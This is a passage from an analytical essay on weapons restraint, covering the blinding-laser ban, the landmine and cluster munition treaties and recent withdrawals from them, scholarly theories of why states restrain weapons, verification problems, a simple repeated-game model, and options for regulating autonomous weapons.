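- **Production.** States may still make the weapons. Ten wanted to ban production as well, but four objected, arguing that this would require inspections.

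Companies and armies used some of this leeway. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that some weapons from before the ban seemed to be returning as dazzlers. But armies have not adopted lasers for permanently blinding soldiers, and Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked remarkably well.

### Did it help that lasers had no debut?

A weapon that has never been proven in war has fewer defenders. No army had built its tactics around blinding lasers, and no general could say that the lasers had saved soldiers' lives. No government had to admit that it had done something cruel in a recent war, either. If Stingray had disabled hundreds of Iraqi tanks in 1991, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to say that it didn't need such weapons.

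The lack of a debut also made a ban harder to get, because for years most governments did not believe the weapons were coming. Doswald-Beck thinks Norinco's advertisement and American production plans changed this. The campaign therefore succeeded during a short period when the weapons were clearly real but armies did not yet depend on them.

However, banning a weapon early is not enough. The Hague conference of 1899 banned both gas shells and bombing from balloons before either had a record in war. States let the bombing ban lapse, and the gas ban failed in its first big war. Governments in 1899 had reason to suspect that both weapons might be very useful, whereas by 1995 the governments closest to developing blinding lasers had decided they could manage without them. The laser ban has also never faced a deadlock like that of 1915, when large armies were willing to try almost anything.

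### Are autonomous weapons like lasers?

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban as proof that governments can prohibit a weapon in advance. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support regulation but think the campaign has copied earlier ones against lasers and landmines too closely. In their view, those campaigns had a simple message about a recognisable object that caused a particular injury. Lasers blind soldiers, and mines blow off civilians' legs. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It causes no distinctive injury, and an autonomous drone can look just like a piloted one from the outside.

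Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, also object to the campaign's emphasis on machines that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because it implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction. They would put human dignity first, arguing that it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, however accurate it is. They would also call for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban. They would rather persuade the CCW to vote by majority than move the talks elsewhere.

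The experiment with the Nigerian scenario supports their warning about accuracy more than their remedy, because many people who cared about dignity seemed willing to set it aside when the autonomous drone was safer.

Rosert and Sauer probably make the laser case look too easy. A dazzler and a blinding laser can also look the same, and may differ only in power or distance from the target. Negotiators dealt with this by banning lasers designed to blind. They could write a similar rule for weapons designed to select and attack people without human approval, although a software update can change a drone's function more easily than a laser's. The Geneva experts' text of September 2026 also shows that states can agree on a definition.

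Rosert and Sauer's advice on the forum has held up less well. The CCW's treaty does not strictly require consensus, but Russia is unlikely to agree to give up its veto. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argued for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, and noted that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had each left after one failed attempt there. Rosert and Sauer had worried that too few states would join a process outside it. At the time only 30 CCW members backed a ban, but far more states are now open to negotiating a binding instrument.

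Campaigners have accepted part of the criticism. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (May 2026) recommends adapting the methods of earlier campaigns while keeping their principles. By 2019, the campaign against autonomous weapons had begun to call for a duty of human control. Neither change addresses the biggest difference from lasers, which is that Russia and the United States want autonomous weapons much more than anyone wanted blinding lasers in 1995.

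## Why were landmines and cluster munitions banned, and why are states leaving the bans?

Blinding lasers had almost no victims when governments banned them, but landmines and cluster munitions had many thousands, mostly civilians, and armies had relied on both weapons for decades. Most governments gave up anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty, and more than a hundred have joined the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Five countries, all neighbours of Russia, have since left the landmine treaty, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the cluster munition treaty. Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations under the landmine treaty until its war ends.

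### Weapons that outlast the war

An anti-personnel mine usually lies just under the soil and explodes when someone steps on it. The blast can tear off a foot and drive dirt and bone fragments deep into the leg. A mine is an autonomous weapon in a crude sense, because a soldier arms it and the victim sets it off. It explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and it can stay dangerous for decades. Some mines in the ground today date from the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

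A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects to cluster munitions because a weapon that covers such a wide area hits civilians along with soldiers when used in a town, and because many submunitions fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines. UN News (2025) notes that people mistake these unexploded submunitions for toys.

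Even a low failure rate leaves many duds. An American M26 rocket carried 644 submunitions, and a launcher could fire twelve rockets, or 7,728 submunitions, in a minute. About 16% of the submunitions failed in US Army tests. At that rate, twelve rockets would leave about 1,240 duds, and a 1% failure rate would still leave 77.

Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The demining charity MAG reports that 84% were civilians. Early figures in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) list 1,602 casualties in Syria and 275 in Ukraine. Syria's count was probably higher because its civil war had mostly ended and people were going home and farming again, while Ukrainians still kept away from the front. Ukraine's worst years may be ahead, because mines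 and other explosives may contaminate more than a fifth of the country.

Most recorded casualties from cluster munitions now occur during attacks. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports 1,063 casualties for 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from remnants. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties.

### What changed in the 1990s

Evidence of the harm caused by cluster munitions existed long before they were banned. The United States dropped more than 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and Sweden and a few other countries proposed a ban on cluster munitions in the 1970s, without success.

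By the early 1990s, surgeons and deminers were treating and counting mine victims in countries such as Afghanistan, Cambodia and Angola, and their organisations began to campaign together for a ban. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. The end of the Cold War probably helped the campaign too, because European armies no longer expected to defend a long front against Soviet tanks.

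Some of the campaign's numbers were uncertain. The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, wrote that more than 100 million mines were probably in the ground. A year later the US State Department put the total at 60 to 70 million. It is also uncertain how far casualties have fallen. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, far below the Red Cross estimate of 2,000 a month, or 24,000 a year. But the recorded total includes only known cases, so the true fall could be smaller.

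### Were mines worth having?

The best-known study of the military value of anti-personnel mines is *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, which the Red Cross published in 1996. Patrick Blagden, a retired British combat engineer, examined 26 conflicts since 1940, and a group of officers from many countries reviewed his work. The study found hardly any case in which the mines had decided the outcome. A minefield delays an attacker for long only if soldiers watch it and shoot at anyone trying to cross, and armies often failed to do this, or even to map the mines.

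The Red Cross already wanted a ban, and its test was demanding, since few single weapons decide a war. But some soldiers agreed with the Red Cross. In April 1996 fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Campaigners also cited US Army records from Vietnam that attributed about a third of American casualties to mines and booby traps, many of which the enemy had made from American parts.

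The serving American chiefs disagreed, telling Congress in July 1997 that their troops still needed mines, above all in South Korea, where the capital is within about 50 kilometres of the North Korean border and minefields might slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. They also wanted to keep systems that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand.

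The two sides were largely talking about different wars. The Red Cross had studied how armies had used mines, often badly. The Pentagon was planning a well-prepared defence against a large invasion, such as one in Korea, and evidence from Angola could not show what mines would do there.

### Two treaties outside the CCW

CCW members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but could not reach consensus on a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and surprised them by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a strategy of working with campaigners, gathering small and middle powers that already supported a ban, and bypassing forums that required consensus.

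At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for its mixed mine systems, and the other countries refused. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept a compromise or leave without a treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines that allows no reservations. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by command.

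The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the landmine ban, but its members have still destroyed more than 55 million mines. According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. That is fair for the United States but overstates the others' restraint, since Russia used mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid huge numbers along their border during a crisis in 2001 and 2002.

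The cluster munition treaty came about in a similar way, but one war added to the pressure for it. During its 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, Israel fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, by UN estimates, about 90% of them in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already close. People returned within days and found submunitions that had failed to explode in their gardens and olive groves. Over the next year and a half, these duds killed or injured nearly 200 civilians.

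The war also discredited self-destructing submunitions as a technical fix. Britain and others had hoped to keep newer models such as the Israeli M85, which had a backup fuse to destroy any that failed to explode. Its makers advertised a failure rate below 1%, but investigators, including the demining group Norwegian People's Aid, found rates of up to about 10% at strike sites in Lebanon.

When a CCW conference that November did not open negotiations on a ban, Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, during the final round in Dublin, Britain gave up the M85, and 107 states adopted the treaty. Britain had used the M85 in Iraq and had argued for keeping it, so its reversal is good evidence that visible harm can change a government's position. But the war in Lebanon sped up an existing campaign. Campaigners had formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, and the Belgian parliament had voted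 for a national ban months before the war.

The 2008 treaty allows munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. This exception matters for autonomous weapons because a submunition's ability to find its own target, which replaces indiscriminate scattering, helps the munition qualify.

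The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine did not join the ban on cluster munitions, and neither did Poland, Finland, Estonia or Latvia. No member has used cluster munitions since joining, as far as Mines Action Canada can confirm.

### Six exits

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munition treaty, saying the country needed every available means of defence. Lithuania became the first member to leave when its exit took effect on 6 March 2025, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

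That same month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", as Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports. Finland joined them, and all five parliaments had approved withdrawal by the end of June.

| State | Parliament's vote | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
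|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 (107–0, 3 abstaining) | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 (157–18) | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025, lower house (413–15, 3 abstaining) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The official reasons for leaving mostly concern the threat these states face. Estonia cites little besides the "deteriorated security situation" in the opening line of its notice to the United Nations (2025). Poland begins its notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) by condemning Russia and Belarus. Ministers and legislators also said they wanted more choice of weapons. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs spoke of "greater flexibility" for the armed forces, and Ināra Mūrniece, who chaired the Latvian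 parliament's foreign affairs committee, told the Saeima (2025) that the army needed room for manoeuvre.

In 2025 Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Karolis Aleksa, said the country would spend hundreds of millions of euros on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, including tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines (LRT, 2025). Lithuania and Finland also planned to produce mines for themselves and for Ukraine. In Estonia, a parliamentary committee introduced a bill to legalise transfers of mines (Riigikogu, *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*).

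### Ukraine's suspension

A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but if the state is at war at that point, it must wait until the war ends. The five departing states were at peace, so they could leave legally after six months. Ukraine would have had to wait, so in July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

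Norway, Austria, Switzerland and several other members formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. In December 2025 a meeting of the members concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine was still bound by it, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The group had warned that accepting a suspension would give other governments a "back door" to drop their commitments in wartime, when civilians most need them. A year later Ukraine still considered the treaty suspended.

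Ukraine's change of position is better evidence of the war's influence than any of its neighbours' statements. In 2023 Ukraine told the treaty's compliance committee that it remained "fully committed" and had no information to support reports that its forces had used anti-personnel mines. By 2025 it had stopped defending the rule, and Mine Action Review (2025) described Ukraine's use of mines as a grave breach.

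Both treaties have kept most of their members. The landmine treaty had 166 in 2025. Five states have since left, and Lebanon joined in May 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, which leaves 162. Its members met in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The cluster munition treaty has 112 members. Its review conference in Laos in September 2026 condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026).

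Demand for cluster munitions seems to be growing among states outside the treaties. The United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine. The United States has also contracted with Israel to make some for US forces, although Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

### Did Ukraine show that armies need anti-personnel mines?

The best evidence that minefields work comes from Ukraine's failed 2023 counteroffensive. In June, brigades with German-designed Leopard 2 tanks and American Bradley fighting vehicles attacked Russian lines in the Zaporizhzhia region, aiming for the Sea of Azov. Near the village of Mala Tokmachka, mines stopped the leading vehicles, and artillery and helicopters hit the columns that bunched up behind them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI found that Russian engineers had deepened many minefields from about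 120 metres to 500, too deep for Ukraine's equipment to clear in one go. Ukraine switched to small groups on foot, and after five months it had advanced about 17 kilometres.

The Russian defences were a striking demonstration mainly of anti-vehicle mines, which stopped the tanks. The landmine treaty has never banned these mines, so Estonia or Poland could have copied the most effective part of the defences without leaving the treaty.

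Anti-personnel mines did help Russia delay Ukraine's advance. Russia laid them among anti-vehicle mines, where they endangered the engineers who had to clear paths by hand and the infantry who went forward once the tanks had failed. The Pentagon wanted its mixed systems to do the same thing in 1997. Nobody can say how much of the delay the anti-personnel mines caused, because Ukraine also faced anti-vehicle mines, drones and artillery in the same minefields, and had too few clearing vehicles and little air support.

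The case for anti-personnel mines became stronger when Russia changed its tactics. By late 2024 it was often attacking with small groups of infantry, which can walk across an anti-vehicle minefield. That November the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, gave this shift as the reason. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who thought that leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

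However, drones were causing most casualties by then, so Ukraine already had another way to stop infantry. Mines have the advantage over drones of working in fog and without a pilot or a radio link. They therefore seem useful to an outnumbered defender, particularly in bad weather. The war has not shown that anti-personnel mines are necessary, because there is no comparable stretch of front where Ukraine fought without them and lost ground as a result.

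Finland wants mines to delay an invader, and even the Red Cross study accepted that a watched minefield can do that. Finland does not expect mines to win a war, but critics sometimes respond as if it did. Norwegian People's Aid, for example, calls the mine outdated and says that no war "is won with a weapon that primarily harms the civilian population".

A better objection is that a defender lays mines on its own land, so its own farmers and children face them afterwards. Norwegian People's Aid expects clearance in Ukraine to take decades. But the same people would also suffer under occupation, and their governments may reasonably accept the danger from mines. MAG acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours when it regretted their withdrawal. The objection is harder to dismiss for a country that never has to fight, since its stocks of mines can still be stolen or sold. Mapping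 minefields well reduces the danger, but armies under attack tend not to do it.

### Russia never joined

The other reason governments give is that the treaty restrains them but not Russia. According to Brovko's *Estonia voted to withdraw from the Convention*, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, made both arguments. He pointed out that Russia is outside the treaty and had used mines widely in Ukraine, and he appealed to the lessons of Russia's aggression. Ukraine's foreign ministry has complained of "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

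Russia's absence from the treaty cannot explain the exits on its own, because Russia was already outside it when all five countries joined. Since then, they have come to think a Russian attack is more likely. The notice in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) describes how far the region's security has changed since Lithuania joined in 2003. Finland had doubts about the treaty even in peacetime and joined only in 2012, partly because its army had long planned to use mines along the border.

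The pattern of exits also suggests that fear mattered more than new knowledge about mines. Armies everywhere could study the minefields of 2023, but only countries bordering Russia left. Britain, Germany and Canada stayed, although they had helped to arm or train the attacking Ukrainian brigades and knew what had stopped them. The comparison is imperfect, because a country that expects to fight abroad has less use for defensive minefields. Norway is a better comparison because it also borders Russia, although only for about 200 kilometres in the far north. It stayed and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

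The landmine treaty's strictness may have made withdrawals more likely. The 1925 protocol on poison gas in practice banned only first use, so a government worried about an enemy that had not joined did not need to leave. The landmine treaty bans use "under any circumstances", even against an enemy who uses mines first. A government that wanted the option of laying mines against a Russian invasion therefore had to leave the whole treaty, including its ban on exporting mines.

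These governments did not reject every limit on weapons. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in the same year that they stopped abstaining on the UN resolution about autonomous weapons.

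## What separates weapons that were restrained from those that were not?

Anti-personnel mines, submarines and bombers have all killed large numbers of civilians, but most governments gave up only the mines. Suffering alone does not explain which weapons states restrain. Several scholars have searched the historical record for a fuller explanation, partly to predict whether a rule on autonomous weapons could work. They agree that military value matters most, but sometimes disagree about how valuable a particular weapon was.

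### Two lists of traits

The law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six properties that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon:

- **Effectiveness.** A weapon resists rules if it can win wars or reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Burning fuel can reach soldiers deep inside a bunker, which helps explain why the CCW only limits incendiary weapons instead of banning them.
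- **Deployment.** Armies resist bans on weapons they already use widely, though landmines show that they sometimes give in.
- **Medical compatibility.** Weapons that cause wounds field hospitals know how to treat usually escape regulation. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect.
- **Disruptiveness.** Established powers often try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and almost always fail. A church council banned the crossbow, which let commoners kill knights, and armies adopted it anyway.
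- **Notoriety.** Public disgust makes rules more likely, and campaigners can build it up over time.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on nuclear weapons.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) looked only at bans and found eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Two of them, unnecessary suffering and an inability to spare civilians, add little, because campaigners allege one or the other about nearly every weapon. The other six are low effectiveness, alternative means to the same end, a clear and narrow text, an earlier rule to build on, public pressure, and commitment from the states that matter. Most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and irreplaceable at the time. Armies could give up blinding lasers more easily because they could still dazzle an enemy.

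Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* had used the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. In reply, Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged the two lists into twelve factors and found that only one, public pressure, favoured such a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought specific rules unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed some of that uncertainty by showing that some of these weapons work, which by Watts's criteria should make states even less willing to accept rules.

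### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two dimensions. The first is desirability, meaning how much states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or strategic stability. A government usually wants to keep a useful weapon for itself and deny it to its enemies, so it has to decide which matters more.

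The second dimension is feasibility, which has four main parts. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do. Their armed forces must be able to observe that line in war. Each state needs some way to check whether the others are complying. Finally, a limit is more likely to succeed when it depends on the cooperation of fewer states.

Japan's experience with guns shows that restraint can be much easier when fewer parties have to agree. Its armies used firearms on a large scale in the 1590s, so their value was obvious. But after one ruler unified the country, the government moved the gunsmiths to a single city in 1607 and soon began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. Firearms remained marginal for about 250 years. Unlike the parties to a modern arms treaty, the government did not need a foreign rival to agree.

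The legal form of a restraint seems to matter much less. No treaty required Germany to withdraw a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, but it did so after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it.

Scharre and Lamberth also argue that simple bans work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Of the three past agreements they list as regulating a weapon's use, they rate those on submarines and on mines under the CCW as failures and the one on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. They rate all four comprehensive bans, on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, as generally successful.

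This comparison probably makes complete bans look more effective than they are, because governments accept them mainly for weapons they think they can do without. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have succeeded where the partial rules failed. Such bans would have been easier to obey, but it is hard to see how states would have agreed to them, since France would not give up its submarines.

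### Six weapons compared

The table applies these ideas to six weapons. The entries are rough judgements, and "military value" means the value governments saw in the weapon when the rule came under pressure.

| Weapon and rule | Military value | Perceived horribleness | Clear line? | Practical to obey in war? | Violations visible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines: spare merchant crews | High | High | Yes | No | Yes | Collapsed, 1939–41 |
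| Bombers: spare civilians | High | High | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Collapsed, 1940 |
| Poison gas: no first use | Moderate | Very high | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly held between states that could retaliate |
| Blinding lasers: no use | Low | High | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Held, but never under heavy pressure |
| Anti-personnel mines: complete ban | Moderate | High | Yes | Yes | Usually | Most members stayed; five left |
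| Cluster munitions: complete ban | Moderate | High | Yes | Yes | Usually | Most members stayed; one left |

The limits on bombers and submarines, which collapsed, stand out because the weapons were very valuable and the rules were impractical in war. Both things were true of both weapons, so we cannot tell from the table which mattered more. Horribleness hardly separates the restrained weapons from the others, because people found all of them horrible. Visibility doesn't separate them either, since the limits on bombers and submarines collapsed even though everyone could see burning cities and sunken ships.

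Nuclear weapons provide limited evidence that countries can refrain from using a weapon of enormous military value, at least when retaliation would be terrible. No country has used one in war since 1945, and a rule against using them is simple and practical to obey. Their military value has still prevented nuclear disarmament.

The last column also depends on what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth's ratings date from 2022, before states began to leave the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Crootof thinks it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. By that standard, the mine and cluster munition bans look much weaker, because the largest military powers never joined them.

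### Is military value really the cause?

Six cases are too few to test five factors, and researchers chose most of these cases because they were already famous. More seriously, researchers often judge a weapon's value after learning whether armies gave it up. Poison gas shows how flexible such judgements can be. Watts doubts that gas was effective, so its ban fits the rule that states give up weak weapons. Crootof notes that gas had proved useful in many situations and counts its ban as an exception to that rule. Scharre and Lamberth also see real advantages in gas, since the threat of it alone forces an enemy to fight in masks.

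Novelty also doesn't explain much, because sources disagree about whether it makes restraint more or less likely. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell's view that armies tend to suppress weapons without a familiar predecessor. Crootof's merged list includes the opposite prediction, that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is *not* novel.

A fairer test would measure a weapon's value by what governments spent and planned before anyone knew the outcome. Gas and blinding lasers look less worthless by that measure than in hindsight, because governments stockpiled gas and were about to buy the lasers.

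Stigma can also make a weapon seem less valuable, because officers don't train with a weapon they expect never to use. Price made this argument about gas in Germany. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, not because a treaty bans them. The treaty may have helped create the belief that these weapons are indiscriminate, and that belief now supports the ban.

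Earlier rules also partly shape which weapons people consider horrible. Police forces use expanding bullets, but many states reject them for war because of an 1899 declaration. Governments may use tear gas on rioters but not on enemy soldiers.

If bans can reduce the value armies see in a weapon, then predictions about arms control based on its present value will be too pessimistic. But that reduction can take decades, and it can be reversed. Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty even though the stigma against mines was well established by then.

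### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces. Such agreements are rare, seemingly in part because each government fears that the others will cheat. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments often refuse to do so.

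Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking or arming. No deal is possible when reassuring one side requires more openness than the other can safely allow. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing militarily useful, however tempting it is to cheat.

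Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq thought the United States would use the information from these inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors never got enough access to convince other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

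Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the largest warships, which rivals could track through ordinary spying.

Inspections have to be more intrusive when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product. Drone guidance is all three, and the banned part may be only software. An inspector who could read that software might also learn how to fool it, which Russian soldiers already try to do with painted stripes.

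Even a perfect inspection would not prove compliance for long, because an army could update its drones after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size, range or warhead. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But armies would have to give up much more under such limits. A ban on all small armed drones would be relatively easy to check, but neither Ukraine nor Russia would accept it while such drones cause most of the casualties.

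A narrow technical test can sometimes distinguish banned weapons from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles, with little disruption to operations. AI has no comparable test. Researchers are developing ways to read what a neural network has learned, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

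### A simple model of restraint

A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how a battlefield demonstration might weaken or strengthen restraint.

Suppose two rivals decide in each round whether to use a weapon. Each side gains *b* if it uses the weapon and loses *c* if the other side does. Assume *c* is greater than *b*, so both are worse off if both use it than if neither does. In a single round, each side would still use the weapon, because doing so adds *b* to its result whatever the other does.

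Repetition can change this. Suppose that one violation ends restraint for good, and let *w* be the weight each side puts on the next round compared with the present one. If *w* is 0.9, a loss next round matters 90% as much as the same loss now. A violator gains *b* at once and then loses *c* − *b* in every later round. All those later rounds together have a weight of *w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint pays if:

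*b* ≤ (*c* − *b*) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to *w* ≥ *b*/*c*. The lower that ratio, the easier it is to sustain restraint.

| | *b* | *c* | Weight needed if rivals notice every violation | Weight needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| After it, if the gain grows faster | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| After it, if the loss grows faster | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

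Two governments that put a weight of 0.7 on the next round and notice every violation hold back before the demonstration, because 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.67. If the demonstration raises the expected gain from 2 to 5 and the expected loss from 3 to 7, restraint collapses. If it raises the gain only to 3 and the loss to 7, restraint becomes much safer, although the weapon is more useful than before. Success in war therefore weakens restraint only if the expected gain grows by a larger percentage than the expected loss. In the case where restraint collapses, the loss grows by more points than the gain, but the gain grows by 150% and the loss by only 133%.

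The loss should grow faster when a weapon does a lot of harm that doesn't help its user win, such as killing civilians or starting a wider war by accident. Gas in 1939 roughly fits this description, because masks had reduced what an army could gain from it on the battlefield, while governments still feared what it would do to their cities. In a video of a drone destroying an air-defence vehicle, by contrast, the attacker gains from nearly all the damage the defender suffers.

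The last column of the table shows why verification matters. If rivals notice a violation with probability *p*, the required weight becomes *b*/(*b* + *p*(*c* − *b*)). When they notice only half of all violations, a weight of 0.7 is enough only if the loss has grown faster. Violations involving autonomy may well go unnoticed, since an army will know that a drone hit its truck but may not know whether a person chose the target.

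Real rivals differ from these two in important ways. One side may gain much more from the weapon than the other. If Ukraine is shorter of soldiers than Russia, for example, it gains much more from autonomy. A government losing a war may care little about later rounds, which was Bevan's objection to the submarine rules in 1935. States also sometimes forgive a violation, as Germany did when it ignored British raids in May 1940.

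### A ban on terminal guidance

Any rule on autonomy in weapons would need many states to agree to it, because the components are cheap and widely available. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright". But possible rules differ greatly in how much armies would have to give up, and armies would have to give up the most under a ban on terminal guidance.

Guidance is a cheap way to counter jamming, and drones that fly far behind the front have no practical alternative to it. The argument that guidance is horrible is also weak, because a person usually still chooses the target, and a drone that hits its target may do less accidental damage than one that drifts off course.

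It would also be hard to define which weapons a ban should cover. Armies have long used "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch, and Crootof cites a warning that states may consider them essential. Most military powers would not join a ban that covered these missiles, but if the ban exempted them, its supporters would need to explain why a cheap drone is worse than an expensive missile.

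This rule was never likely, and combat in Ukraine has made it much harder to achieve. Negotiators could still produce something like it by accident if they defined autonomous weapons too broadly. Crootof describes the difficulty of setting a threshold for autonomy, since a low one drives states away and a high one leaves out the weapons that first worried people.

### A ban on machines that select people

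Armies would give up less under a ban on weapons that pick out people as targets than under a broader ban on autonomous weapons. The best evidence for autonomy's military value comes from attacks on supply vehicles, which the narrower ban could allow. Against infantry, armies already have an effective alternative in drones with human pilots, though it may become less satisfactory if pilots run short or jamming gets worse.

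The idea of a machine choosing whom to kill also provokes the strongest moral objections, so this rule does best on Scharre and Lamberth's first dimension. In the model, misidentifying people adds more to the loss than to the gain, because killing a farmer doesn't help an army win.

Like the laser ban, the rule could depend on what a weapon is designed to do. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules have a better chance if they are based on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details that may change. There would still be awkward cases, because a drone that looks only for trucks will also kill their drivers. The drone that chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia may not have been looking for people, so this ban might not have covered it.

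That attack also suggests a way to check compliance without opening bases to inspectors, which avoids some of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. If investigators can read a wrecked drone's software, as they could there, and find that it recognises human figures, they have evidence of a violation. This method will work less well once armies encrypt their software or make it erase itself, and outsiders would need access to the wreckage before they could trust one side's account.

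Recent combat has helped this rule's prospects by making the harm easier to imagine, and it has not yet shown that armies need machines to hunt people. But it has also spread the computers and software such machines would need, and an army with drones trained to find trucks could retrain them to find soldiers.

### A requirement of human control

A strict version of this rule would require a person to approve each target. Like the submarine rules of 1930, it would hamper armies most where the weapon is most useful, which for autonomous weapons is under heavy jamming.

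Combat has made the strict version much harder to accept. Ukraine's mid-range drones already seem to find their own targets, and an army with such drones would have to give up a capability it uses, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving up one it only plans to have.

A looser version would let a person set the area, the time limit and the type of target, then leave the rest to the weapon. Many armies could accept that, but it might restrain them very little. The Pentagon's directive already seems to allow it.

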